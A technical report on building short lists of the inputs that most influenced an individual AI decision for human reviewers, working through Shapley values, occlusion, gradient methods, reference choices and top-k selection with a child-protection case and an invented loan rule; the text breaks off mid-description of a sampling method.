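# Top-factor distillation: naming the few inputs that most drove an AI decision, for the people who check it

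## What a top-factor list is and what a reviewer needs from it

A top-factor list names the few inputs that most influenced a particular AI decision, for the person who has to check it. Typical entries would be a missed payment for a refused loan, or several earlier referrals for a child's high risk score. The techniques for making these lists come from feature attribution (the study of how much each input counts in a model's output), credit scoring, research on how language models explain their own answers, and experiments on people who decide with an AI's help. "Top-factor distillation" is a convenient label for the whole process, not an established term.

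In this report, "distillation" means reducing the explanation of one AI decision to a few lines of text, while leaving the deciding model unchanged. In machine learning, the word usually means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that the small model can do the same job with less computation. The two senses are close in some methods, which fit a small, readable model to the large one and take the factors from the small one. Even then, the small model is used only for the explanation and decides no cases.

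### One case, 461 inputs

A child-protection office in Colorado illustrates the reviewer's position well. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 social workers and supervisors there. They meet in teams to decide which reports of suspected abuse need an investigation. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details, and decides after a minute or two of discussion. The county was introducing a model that takes 461 inputs, including the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and past court involvement. It returns a single number from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will be taken from home under a removal order within two years.

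The teams saw only the score. When it conflicted with their own view, they sometimes ignored it and sometimes guessed at what had produced it. One team told the researchers, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

Showing a screener all 461 inputs would not help. In five to ten minutes, that allows about a second for each and leaves no time for the caller's account or for debate among colleagues. Zytek and colleagues at first displayed the contribution of every input, including many with a weight at or near zero, and one participant complained of "too many factors". They then cut the default view to ten and put the rest behind a button. With the top three or four entries in such a list, a screener has time to look each one up in the file, ask whether it is true and relevant to this child, and notice if something important that the caller reported is missing.

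The 13 screeners in the user study marked the case-level view as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses they completed, which is evidence that they liked it. The case data were synthetic and had no real outcomes, so the study could not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

Ten factors is still a long list by everyday standards. Miller (2017) reviewed the philosophy and psychology of explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and bias affects the choice. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, argues that people decide from a simple gist, so a system should supply no more detail than the decision requires. The report also quotes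 the US rule that requires lenders to disclose their "principal reasons" for refusing credit. The number of factors varies in practice, and the fraud analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) saw six per transaction.

### A loan rule small enough to check by hand

The ideas are easier to pin down on a model with nothing hidden. Take an invented lender that records four yes/no facts about each applicant, counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and computes

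Risk = 30A + 24·max(B, C) + 8D

The lender refuses anyone with a risk of 50 or more.

| Fact | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Points it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missed payment | yes | no | 30 |
| B: high card use | yes | no | 24, shared with C |
| C: short credit history | yes | no | 24, shared with B |
| D: many recent enquiries | yes | no | 8 |
| Risk | 62 | 0 | |

The term max(B, C) is 1 if either or both facts hold, so high card use and a short history together add 24 points, the same as either one alone. The refused applicant, whose case the reviewer must check, has all four facts against her and scores 30 + 24 + 8 = 62. The comparison applicant has none of them against her and scores 0.

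A refusal requires a missed payment plus high card use, short history or both, which gives a risk of 54. Without that combination, the risk is at most 38. Recent enquiries therefore raise the risk by 8 points but never change a decision. Miller uses the same pattern, one necessary cause plus either of two others, as an example of how causes combine in ordinary life.

### The terms

A factor is a unit of input that the reviewer can recognise, such as a field in a form, a passage in a document, a concept that runs through a text, or a result that a search tool returned to a language model. Machine-learning researchers say "feature", but Zytek and colleagues learned that "factor" was more familiar to screeners. Many model inputs don't qualify. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) describes units that use vocabulary users know, are worded in the way most natural to them, and are tied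 to real-world quantities they can reason about. Age meets these criteria, but the logarithm of humidity does not, because few people can reason with it even though it is readable.

An attribution score measures how far one factor moved the model's output on one input. In the loan case, changing only the missed payment to "no" lowers the risk from 62 to 32, which suggests a score of 30. (The altered application is a counterfactual input, meaning the same case with one or more factors changed to see whether the decision changes.) Changing only the high card use leaves the risk at 62, because the short history is enough to keep the 24 points in place. It would be odd to score card use at 0 or to credit both facts with the full 24 points, and scoring methods differ in how they handle such cases.

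A method measures a factor's influence against a comparison case called the reference input, which many papers call a baseline. In the Colorado tool this was the average referred child, so two past referrals could count as lowering the risk. Some comparison is unavoidable because, according to Miller's review, people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened instead of something else. Eight legs explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", but not why it chose "spider" instead of "octopus". The choice of reference input can also remove a factor altogether. If the loan's reference applicant had missed a payment too, only 32 points would be left to explain, and none of them would be due to the missed payment.

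A top-factor list is a local explanation, which concerns one decision. A global explanation covers a model's behaviour as a whole. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for organisations that use AI, makes the same distinction and gives local explanation priority, because the person affected wants to understand a specific result. "Missed payments carry the most weight" is a true global statement about the loan rule, but it doesn't help an applicant who never missed one. The Colorado screeners also had a global ranking of factors, but nobody in the user study marked it as helpful, though screeners had earlier thought it might suit training.

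The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and plausible if it convinces people. "Low income" would be a plausible reason for refusing the loan but an unfaithful one, since the rule doesn't use income. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. One Colorado participant could not believe a list that showed two parents' missing birth dates as lowering a child's risk. The model was a regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, so the list probably described the model correctly and the oddity lay in what the model had learned.

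Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read a convincing account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend and mistake it for the program's real reasoning. They also show that an explanation can help users without being accurate. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer.

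They think perfect faithfulness is too much to ask, because any explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers can only test it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

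### From model to list

Making a top-factor list takes six steps: choose the units, score them, keep a few, put those into words, test whether they really drove the decision, and show the result to a reviewer. The Colorado tool shows how much depends on decisions that seem routine.

The model recorded a child's age several times, once as a number and again as a set of yes/no age bands. Screeners could see a large contribution from an age band and none from age itself. Zytek and colleagues merged such inputs into one factor and added up their contributions. Cutting the list before merging could drop every part of a factor that belonged near the top. They calculated the contributions with SHAP, a widely used method with roots in game theory, and limited the list to ten factors.

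The researchers then reworded the factors. They replaced "Child has siblings: False" with a plain statement that the child has no siblings. They also renamed "positive" and "negative" contributions as risk factors and protective factors, because a social worker would not call a rise in a child's risk positive. They suspected that sorting the same factors in the opposite order could lead to different decisions, since people give too much weight to what they have just read.

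Asking users for their opinion, or trying the interface on them as the Sibyl studies did, does not check the scores against the model. That check is fairly simple for a weighted sum but much harder for opaque systems, for which organisations most need explanations. The ICO warns that after-the-fact tools for explaining these systems are often imperfect approximations that can mislead people who rely on them too heavily.

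### Three uses

A reviewer may want a top-factor list to help predict what the model will do, spot a wrong decision, or contest one. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng et al., 2022) gives a formal reason for keeping the first two apart. If f(x) is the right answer in case x and g(x) is the model's answer, the model errs wherever f(x) ≠ g(x). An explanation computed from the model carries information about g, so it can help a reviewer predict what the model will do. By itself it cannot reveal f, or the cases where f and g differ, so the reviewer needs knowledge of the task to find those.

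Suppose the refused applicant's list is "missed payment, high card use". A reviewer can predict the refusal from this list, because the lender refuses everyone with both, but can't tell from it whether this applicant would have repaid. A loan officer who knows that the payment failed through the bank's own fault can use the list to find the relevant line of the file and see that the refusal is suspect. Without knowing that, the officer can't tell from the list whether the refusal was a mistake.

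In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe error detection as one way human oversight can reduce harm. They say its success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A top-factor list can make errors easier to detect, but it does little for a reviewer who is untrained or has no authority to overrule the system.

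Experiments also show that what helps people predict an AI's answers may not help them catch its mistakes or make decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found with 3,800 participants that a model was easier to predict when it used few inputs and people could see how it worked, but that seeing how it worked could make its large mistakes harder to catch. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from tasks where people predict an AI's answer did not carry over to tasks where they decide with its help.

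Contesting a decision has different requirements again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving the affected person information she can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. It separates this from recourse, which is advice on what to change before the next application. Suppose a rejected applicant is given the list "missed payment, high card use". She proves that the card-use entry is wrong, and the lender corrects it and runs the case again, but the risk is still 62. If she had disproved the missed payment instead, the risk would have dropped to 32 and she would have got the loan. "Missed payment" alone is therefore the better list for contesting the decision. But it would mislead anyone who wanted to predict the model, because an applicant with a missed payment and many enquiries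 scores only 38 and is approved.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that standard explanations can overturn a decision. An explanation might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which sounds like a mistake. But this shows at most that the model is wrong in some cases similar to the applicant's, and her own refusal may still be correct. They accept stronger grounds, such as a wrong input value whose correction would change the outcome. In the loan case, an error in the missed-payment entry meets that condition, but an error in the card-use entry alone does not. Huang and Grote require less to trigger a review, only enough evidence that an error is a serious possibility. The two positions are compatible, because an odd-looking factor may be enough to justify a review but not to overturn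 the decision.

Huang and Grote give an example of a data error in which a bank turns down a mortgage applicant, Aisha, for a high debt-to-income ratio, but the figure on file is wrong. The factor's name alone would not expose the mistake. She needs to see the recorded value, and they think the bank would do better to confirm the whole record with her. Printing the value beside each listed factor lets her check only that part of the record.

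They also object to giving people only the primary reason. If a job applicant would have succeeded had he been of another race, with everything else the same, that should be enough for him to contest the rejection, even if lack of experience weighed more. A list ranked by influence and cut after the third or fourth entry could omit race in such a case, even if every entry on it were accurate.

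## Scoring how much each input moved the decision

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to measure how much one input moved the output, an analyst has to choose a replacement value for it and decide how to handle the other inputs. Scoring methods differ mainly in how they make these two choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. For the invented loan rule, the choice of method changes which factor ranks second.

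### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one input to its reference value, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If f(x) is the model's output for case x, then

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i set to its reference value)

Image researchers call this occlusion because an early version slid a patch across a picture and recorded how the prediction changed at each position. The method takes four extra runs for the refused applicant, whose risk is 62.

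| Fact changed to "no" | New risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed payment | 32 | 30 |
| B: high card use | 62 | 0 |
| C: short credit history | 62 | 0 |
| D: many recent enquiries | 54 | 8 |

A list made from these scores would read "missed payment, recent enquiries". It would explain the refusal poorly because it includes enquiries, which never change a decision, and leaves out both card use and short history, which can substitute for each other. The scores also add up to only 38, although the applicant's risk is 62 points above the reference applicant's. B and C share the missing 24 points.

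Starting from the reference applicant and adding one fact at a time has the opposite fault of counting the shared points twice. The scores are then 30, 24, 24 and 8, which add up to 86.

Removing B and C together would reveal their effect, since the risk then falls to 38, but the analyst would have to know which pair to try. The Colorado child-protection model has 461 inputs. Scoring them one at a time takes 462 runs, and trying every pair takes another 106,030. Even then, the analyst would miss the effect of three inputs if any one of them could make up for the loss of the other two.

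One-at-a-time scores do show an applicant how far the risk would fall if a single entry turned out to be wrong. For someone contesting only the card-use entry, the correct score is 0.

### Shapley values

The usual way to divide shared points comes from game theory. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split a joint gain among the players who contributed to it. Sarpong and Commey trace the use of this method for individual predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Lundberg and Lee gave the approach its popular name, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

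The calculation starts with the reference applicant and switches the facts to the refused applicant's values one by one, recording how much the risk rises at each switch. It repeats this for all 24 possible orders of the four facts, then averages the rises for each fact. The missed payment adds 30 points in every order, and the enquiries add 8. High card use adds 24 points if it comes before the short history and nothing if it comes after. It comes before the short history in half of the orders, so its average is 12 points. The short history also averages 12.

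| Fact | Removed one at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed payment | 30 | 30 |
| B: high card use | 0 | 12 |
| C: short credit history | 0 | 12 |
| D: many recent enquiries | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 38 | 62 |

Card use and short history now share second place, and enquiries drop to last.

The general formula groups together the orders that have the same facts ahead of fact i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

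Here d is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For card use, the difference in the second bracket is 24 whenever S lacks the short history. Four sets lack it: the empty set, with weight 1/4, and {A}, {D} and {A, D}, with weight 1/12 each. These weights add up to 1/2, which gives 1/2 × 24 = 12.

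Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the case's output and the reference output.
- Symmetry: two factors that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- Dummy: a factor that never changes v gets 0.
- Additivity: if one model is the sum of two others, so are its scores.

The loan rule is small enough to show why these conditions allow only one set of scores. When B and C can only be 0 or 1, 24·max(B, C) equals 24B + 24C − 24BC. The rule is therefore a sum of five pieces: 30A, 24B, 24C, −24BC and 8D. When a piece involves only one fact, the dummy and completeness conditions assign its full value to that fact. B and C play the same role in −24BC, so symmetry gives each of them −12. By additivity, each fact's score is the sum of its shares, so B gets 24 − 12 = 12. Any rule on yes/no facts can be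 split up this way, and the general proof uses the same steps.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different set of conditions. The most useful condition for a reviewer is consistency. If a lender changes its model so that a fact counts for at least as much as before in every combination, that fact's score cannot go down.

The conditions make the split orderly, but no single change to any file would move the risk by the 12 points assigned to high card use. Removing high card use from this applicant's file would leave her risk unchanged, and adding it to a clean file would raise the risk by 24 points. Sarpong and Commey found this kind of error in published applied papers, where people mistake a score for the effect of changing one input.

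### Getting the scores without trying every combination

Calculating exact Shapley values requires v(S) for every set of inputs, which takes 2^d runs of the model. The loan example has four inputs, so it takes 16 runs. Twenty inputs take about a million, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation infeasible, and 461 inputs would take about 6 × 10^138. Analysts therefore estimate the values or take advantage of the model's structure.

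One estimate draws some orders at random and averages each input's contribution across them. Each order takes about d runs and gives one contribution for every input. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. Two estimates for the same applicant can therefore rank closely scored factors differently.

KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, treats the problem as a regression. The analyst draws sets of factors, runs the model on each, and fits a formula that just adds up one number per factor present:

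g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if factor i has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference value. A set of size s gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four facts, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 each and sets of two get 1/8. Very small and very large sets count most because they show a factor nearly alone or nearly last. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the formula to match the reference applicant and the refused applicant exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting to all the sets with these weights returns the Shapley values. (LIME, a method that comes up later among small readable models, fits the same kind of formula with different weights.) The fit can be poor in between. For an applicant with high card use and nothing else, the loan formula predicts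 a risk of 12, and the true figure is 24.

In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compared the main estimation methods on three datasets where they could calculate the correct values. With 10 and with 79 inputs, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set of inputs with the inputs it left out settled fastest. With 280 inputs, methods that score each input separately did better, probably because they can take more samples for inputs whose contributions vary. Most of the 280 may have contributed little, so sampling them all evenly would waste runs. When the researchers added 100 useless inputs to the 10-input dataset, these adaptive methods were also affected least.

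TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring and other work with tables of data. A tree sends each case through a series of yes/no tests to a leaf, an end point that holds a number. Only the inputs tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether a case reaches it, so the algorithm can calculate each leaf's share of the scores directly. Additivity then lets it sum the results over all the trees. For T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D, the number of steps grows with T·L·D². For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 80,000 elementary steps, which is trivial for a computer.

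### Gradients

For neural networks there is a cheaper source of information. The software that trains them can calculate the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, in one backward pass through the network. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input scores every input with one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. The scores are exact for a weighted sum measured against zero, but the method can miss an important input whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the output by 0.993, almost as much as it can rise. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the method gives x a score of 0.034, even though x is the model's only input.

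Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the slope along the whole way from the reference input x′ to the case x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the case. The small rises in f along that line add up to the total rise, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do. In the example, the score becomes 0.993. In practice, the software takes 20 to 300 steps along the line, each with a forward and a backward pass.

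Yes/no facts, like those in the loan example, are a problem for gradient methods. An applicant cannot have half a missed payment, but the straight line passes through such points. The results therefore depend on how someone wrote the rule for applicants who cannot exist. If the shared term is written as 24(B + C − BC), its slope in both B and C is zero at the refused applicant, because either fact alone already gives the full 24. Gradient times input then gives 30, 0, 0, 8, the same as removing one fact at a time, and integrated gradients gives 30, 12, 12, 8, the same as Shapley.

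Writing the rule as 24·max(B, C) doesn't change the result for any real applicant, but the straight line now runs through points where B = C and the slope is undefined. Software that splits ties evenly would give card use and short history 12 points each, while software that always picks the first input would give card use all 24.

Whether integrated gradients agrees with Shapley values depends on the form of the function. For f = x₁²x₂, measured from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both sets of scores add up to 1, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

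The table gives the cost of scoring one case against a single reference input.

| Method | Runs of the model | With 461 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | d + 1 | 462 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | about 6 × 10^138 |
| Shapley values from M random orders | about M·d | about 46,000 for 100 orders |
| KernelSHAP | one per sampled set | as many as the analyst chooses |
| TreeSHAP (tree models only) | none; steps grow with T·L·D² | depends on the trees |
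| Gradient times input | one forward and one backward pass | the same |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | the same |

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals and a smooth enough function, so they do not suit decision trees. Anyone who can submit inputs and read the outputs can use removal, random orders or KernelSHAP.

### Choosing the reference input

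All the loan scores so far compare the refused applicant with someone who has none of the four facts against her. Suppose the lender instead compares her with a typical young applicant, with a short credit history and nothing else on file. That person's risk is 24, which leaves 38 points to explain. The short history scores 0 because both applicants have it. High card use also scores 0, because the short history already accounts for the 24 points. The Shapley values are 30, 0, 0 and 8, so recent enquiries rank second again, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

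Averaging over many reference applicants reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If a share p of them have a short history as their only problem and the rest have no problems, card use and short history each score 12(1 − p). Both scores drop below the 8 points for enquiries once p exceeds one third. A lender could change the order of its reasons for refusal just by drawing its reference applicants from younger customers.

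Zero is a common default for the reference value, but it can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that includes a person's gender. For the same male applicant, being male scores 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1. The −10 makes it look as though being male had lowered his result. Using the average person as the reference removes this discrepancy, but that person is half male and half female, and the output for such a person may mean little if the model is more complicated than a weighted sum.

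Sarpong and Commey do not consider this dependence a fault, as long as whoever reports the scores states the reference and does not present the result as the only possible one. A reviewer's reference should be a comparison that matters to the case. Scores that compare an older man's predicted risk of death with the whole population's will mostly reflect his age, so a reviewer who wants to see what is unusual about him should compare him with other older men.

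### Filling in correlated inputs

In the loan rule, card use and short history overlap inside the formula. Inputs can also overlap in the data, which has caused a longer debate.

Suppose the lender also records late fees (E), but the rule ignores them. Half of all past applicants have a missed payment, and missed payments and late fees always occur together. The reference is now the whole group of past applicants. The missed-payment term is worth 30 points to our applicant and 15 to the average past applicant, so the difference to explain is 15 points.

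An analyst who treats the inputs as independent fills in unknown facts from past applicants at random, whatever is already known about this one:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where E[ ] means the average, x_S the known facts and X_rest the values drawn for the others. Learning about the late fee then has no effect, since the rule never reads it. The missed payment gets all 15 points and the late fee gets 0.

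Filling in conditionally means drawing only from past applicants who match the facts already known:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Now the missed payment can be inferred from the late fee. Whichever of the two is added first raises the expected risk by 15 points, and the other adds nothing. Each averages 7.5 points over the two orders, so the late fee gets half the credit even though it played no part in the decision.

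This doesn't break the dummy condition, because the condition concerns v, not the model, and the late fee does change the conditional v. The two ways of filling in agree when the inputs are independent. Researchers also call the independent version marginal or interventional, and the conditional version observational.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. Their case for independent filling uses loans from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of score, and then set the inputs to their average values one after another, up to ten. Following the independent ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. The result is less of a test than it seems. The model was a form of regression, and for such a model the independent score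 is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the input's weight and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the model's log odds of default change when someone sets the input to its average, so the independent ranking was bound to do well. Still, the experiment shows what an applicant would lose by following the conditional ranking, which sends her to inputs that the model barely uses.

Their health example shows the same behaviour in real data. Their model predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. It did not use body mass index, but conditional scores still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with waist size.

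Conditional filling is useful to someone looking for hidden discrimination, who may want to know that a model's output follows race or postcode even though neither is an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Conditional filling also suits scientists who care more about the world than about one model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group, so scores that credited only the genes it used missed some of the 40, and conditional scores found more of them.

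The main objection to independent filling is that it creates impossible cases, such as an applicant with a late fee and no missed payment. The training data contains no such applicants, so the model's output for them is unreliable. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where many of the filled-in points fall well outside the training data. The difference between real and filled-in cases also makes cheating possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the scores didn't reveal the bias.

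Conditional filling avoids impossible cases, but analysts have to estimate how every set of inputs relates to every other. Looking for past cases that match exactly soon fails because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues point out, very few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall. Analysts can accept near matches or train a second model to fill the gaps, but with real data they have few ways to check how good the result is.

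*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* finds serious problems with both versions. Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that any method has to divide credit among correlated inputs somehow, and that the weights of an ordinary regression have the same difficulty. That is a fair defence of Shapley values against other methods, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has a list of factors and doesn't know which version produced it. The reviewer can't tell from the name SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee defined the scores conditionally and then assumed independence to make them practical to compute, and TreeSHAP comes in both versions.

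Independent filling is the better default for checking a single decision. It picks out entries the model used, so the reviewer can look them up and knows that correcting them might matter. A conditional list could lead her to check the late-fee record, even though correcting it would change nothing. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also favours the independent version for a loan applicant who wants to know what would directly help, and proposes a way to break up the scores that connects the two versions. An office worried about proxies for race or sex could also run conditional scores as a separate audit.

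### Can an irrelevant input outrank a relevant one?

Some researchers think Shapley scores can mislead even when the inputs are independent and the calculation is exact. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found cases where an input irrelevant to a prediction scored higher than one that mattered, and others where an input that mattered scored 0. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) then proved that such cases exist for any number of inputs above two or three.

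Their argument depends on a strict definition of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their values in this case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. The loan refusal has two such sets, one containing missed payment and high card use, the other missed payment and short history. Recent enquiries are in neither, so by this definition they are irrelevant to the refusal, although their Shapley value is 8.

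Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs. The model's output is:

| | Input 2 is 0 | Input 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. Input 1 settles this alone, because the output is 1 whenever input 1 is 1. When input 1 is 0, the output is -0.5 if input 2 is 0 and 1.5 if input 2 is 1. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning input 1 first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning input 2 first raises it to 1.25, and learning input 1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. Input 1's score is the average of these two changes, which is 0. Input 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 0.25. A list cut to one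 entry would name input 2, which made no difference, and leave out input 1, which determined the output.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the critics called any explanation tool based on Shapley values fundamentally flawed. A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva narrowed the criticism in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), keeping Shapley's formula but changing v, the value it divides up. v(S) is usually an average output. In a corrected version, it is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if not. An input then earns credit when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains. In the two-input example, input 1 scores 1 and input 2 scores 0. For the loan refusal, the corrected scores are 2/3 for the missed payment, 1/6 each for card use and short history, and 0 for enquiries.

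The ordinary scores can be defended as measuring something else, which is how the output got from an average of 0.75 to 1. Along the way, input 1 does push the output up and down by equal amounts. Sarpong and Commey take this view of attribution failures in general, saying that people use methods to answer questions they were not designed for. This defense is mathematically sound, but it does little to help a reviewer who takes "top factors" to mean the things that decided the case.

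It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that misleading cases exist and believe there are many, but they built their functions to produce such cases and assumed that every combination of inputs is equally likely. Real models and applicants are different, so the proof doesn't show how common misleading cases are among them.

Corrected scores also have drawbacks. To confirm that a set of inputs is sufficient, software has to rule out every combination of the other inputs that would change the prediction, which can be very hard for a large model. Those combinations include people who could not exist, so the objection to independent filling applies here too. Létoffé and colleagues' 2024 paper identifies types of model for which the calculation is manageable. It also proposes a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with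 almost no loss of speed.

Scoring the decision instead of the number behind it is sometimes enough. If the lender counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and keeps the clean reference applicant, ordinary Shapley values for the loan are also 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. Enquiries drop off the list because they never change a decision. This does not always work, because ordinary Shapley values also mislead in some of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples where the outputs are already yes/no. In one example with four inputs, an irrelevant input scores 0.083 and a relevant one scores 0, whereas the corrected scores are 0 and 1/6.

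## Cutting the scores to a short list

The usual way to shorten a list of scores is to keep the k highest, where k is the number of factors the reviewer will see. That works for a weighted sum, where each factor adds its points regardless of the others. In other models, factors can overlap, depend on each other or have opposite effects, and then the k highest-scoring factors may not be the best set of k.

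### Why the highest scores can make a poor set

The refused loan applicant has Shapley values of 30 for the missed payment (A), 12 each for high card use (B) and short credit history (C), and 8 for recent enquiries (D). Suppose her list can name only two factors.

| Pair listed | Sum of Shapley values | Risk with only these facts present | Risk after removing only these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, or A with C | 42 | 54 | 32 |
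| A with D | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| B with C | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| B with D, or C with D | 20 | 32 | 54 |

A (the missed payment) and B (card use) account for 42 of the 62 points. An applicant with only those two facts against her scores 54, which is enough for a refusal. Removing both from this applicant's file lowers her risk by only 30, all of it from the missed payment, because her short history still adds the 24 points it shares with card use. The 42 is the average of 54 and 30. Correcting A and D would lower her risk more than correcting any other two entries, although D has the lowest score.

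Overlap can spoil longer lists too. A, B and C have the three highest scores, but together they produce a risk of 54, while A, B and D produce the full 62.

Factors that only work together cause the opposite problem. A fraud model might add 20 points only when a payment both comes from a new device and goes to a new payee, and 12 points when the amount is large. For a payment with all three features, the Shapley values are 10 for the new device, 10 for the new payee and 12 for the large amount. A list of two would name the large amount and one of the others, which together add 12 points, even though the new device and new payee together add 20.

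Inputs can push a decision in opposite directions, so whoever makes the short list must also choose whether to include both kinds. Suppose a large loan raises an applicant's risk by 20 points, a high income lowers it by 19 and a recent move raises it by 6. A two-item list ranked by size names the loan and the income, which together raised the risk by only one point. If the list includes only increases, it names the loan and the move, and the reviewer doesn't learn that the income almost cancelled out the loan.

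Ties also need a rule. Card use and short history both score 12, so a list of two has to drop one of them arbitrarily. If the software breaks ties by column order, every applicant with the same tie will be told about her card use but not her short history.

### Spending model runs near the cut-off

Software that estimates every score by sampling can spend most of its effort on factors that have no chance of making the list. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) treats finding the k highest Shapley values as a separate task, in which the exact scores don't matter as long as the right factors rank highest. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the k slot machines with the highest average payout without wasting coins on poor ones. Here each factor is a machine, a pull is one random measurement of what the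 factor adds, and the average payout is the factor's Shapley value.

Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), measures all the factors against the same random set. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a set size from 0 to the number of factors, with every size equally likely, and draw a random set of that size.
2. Run the model with the factors in the set at the applicant's values and the rest at their reference values.
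3. For each factor in turn, run the model again with that factor switched into or out of the set, and record how much difference it makes.

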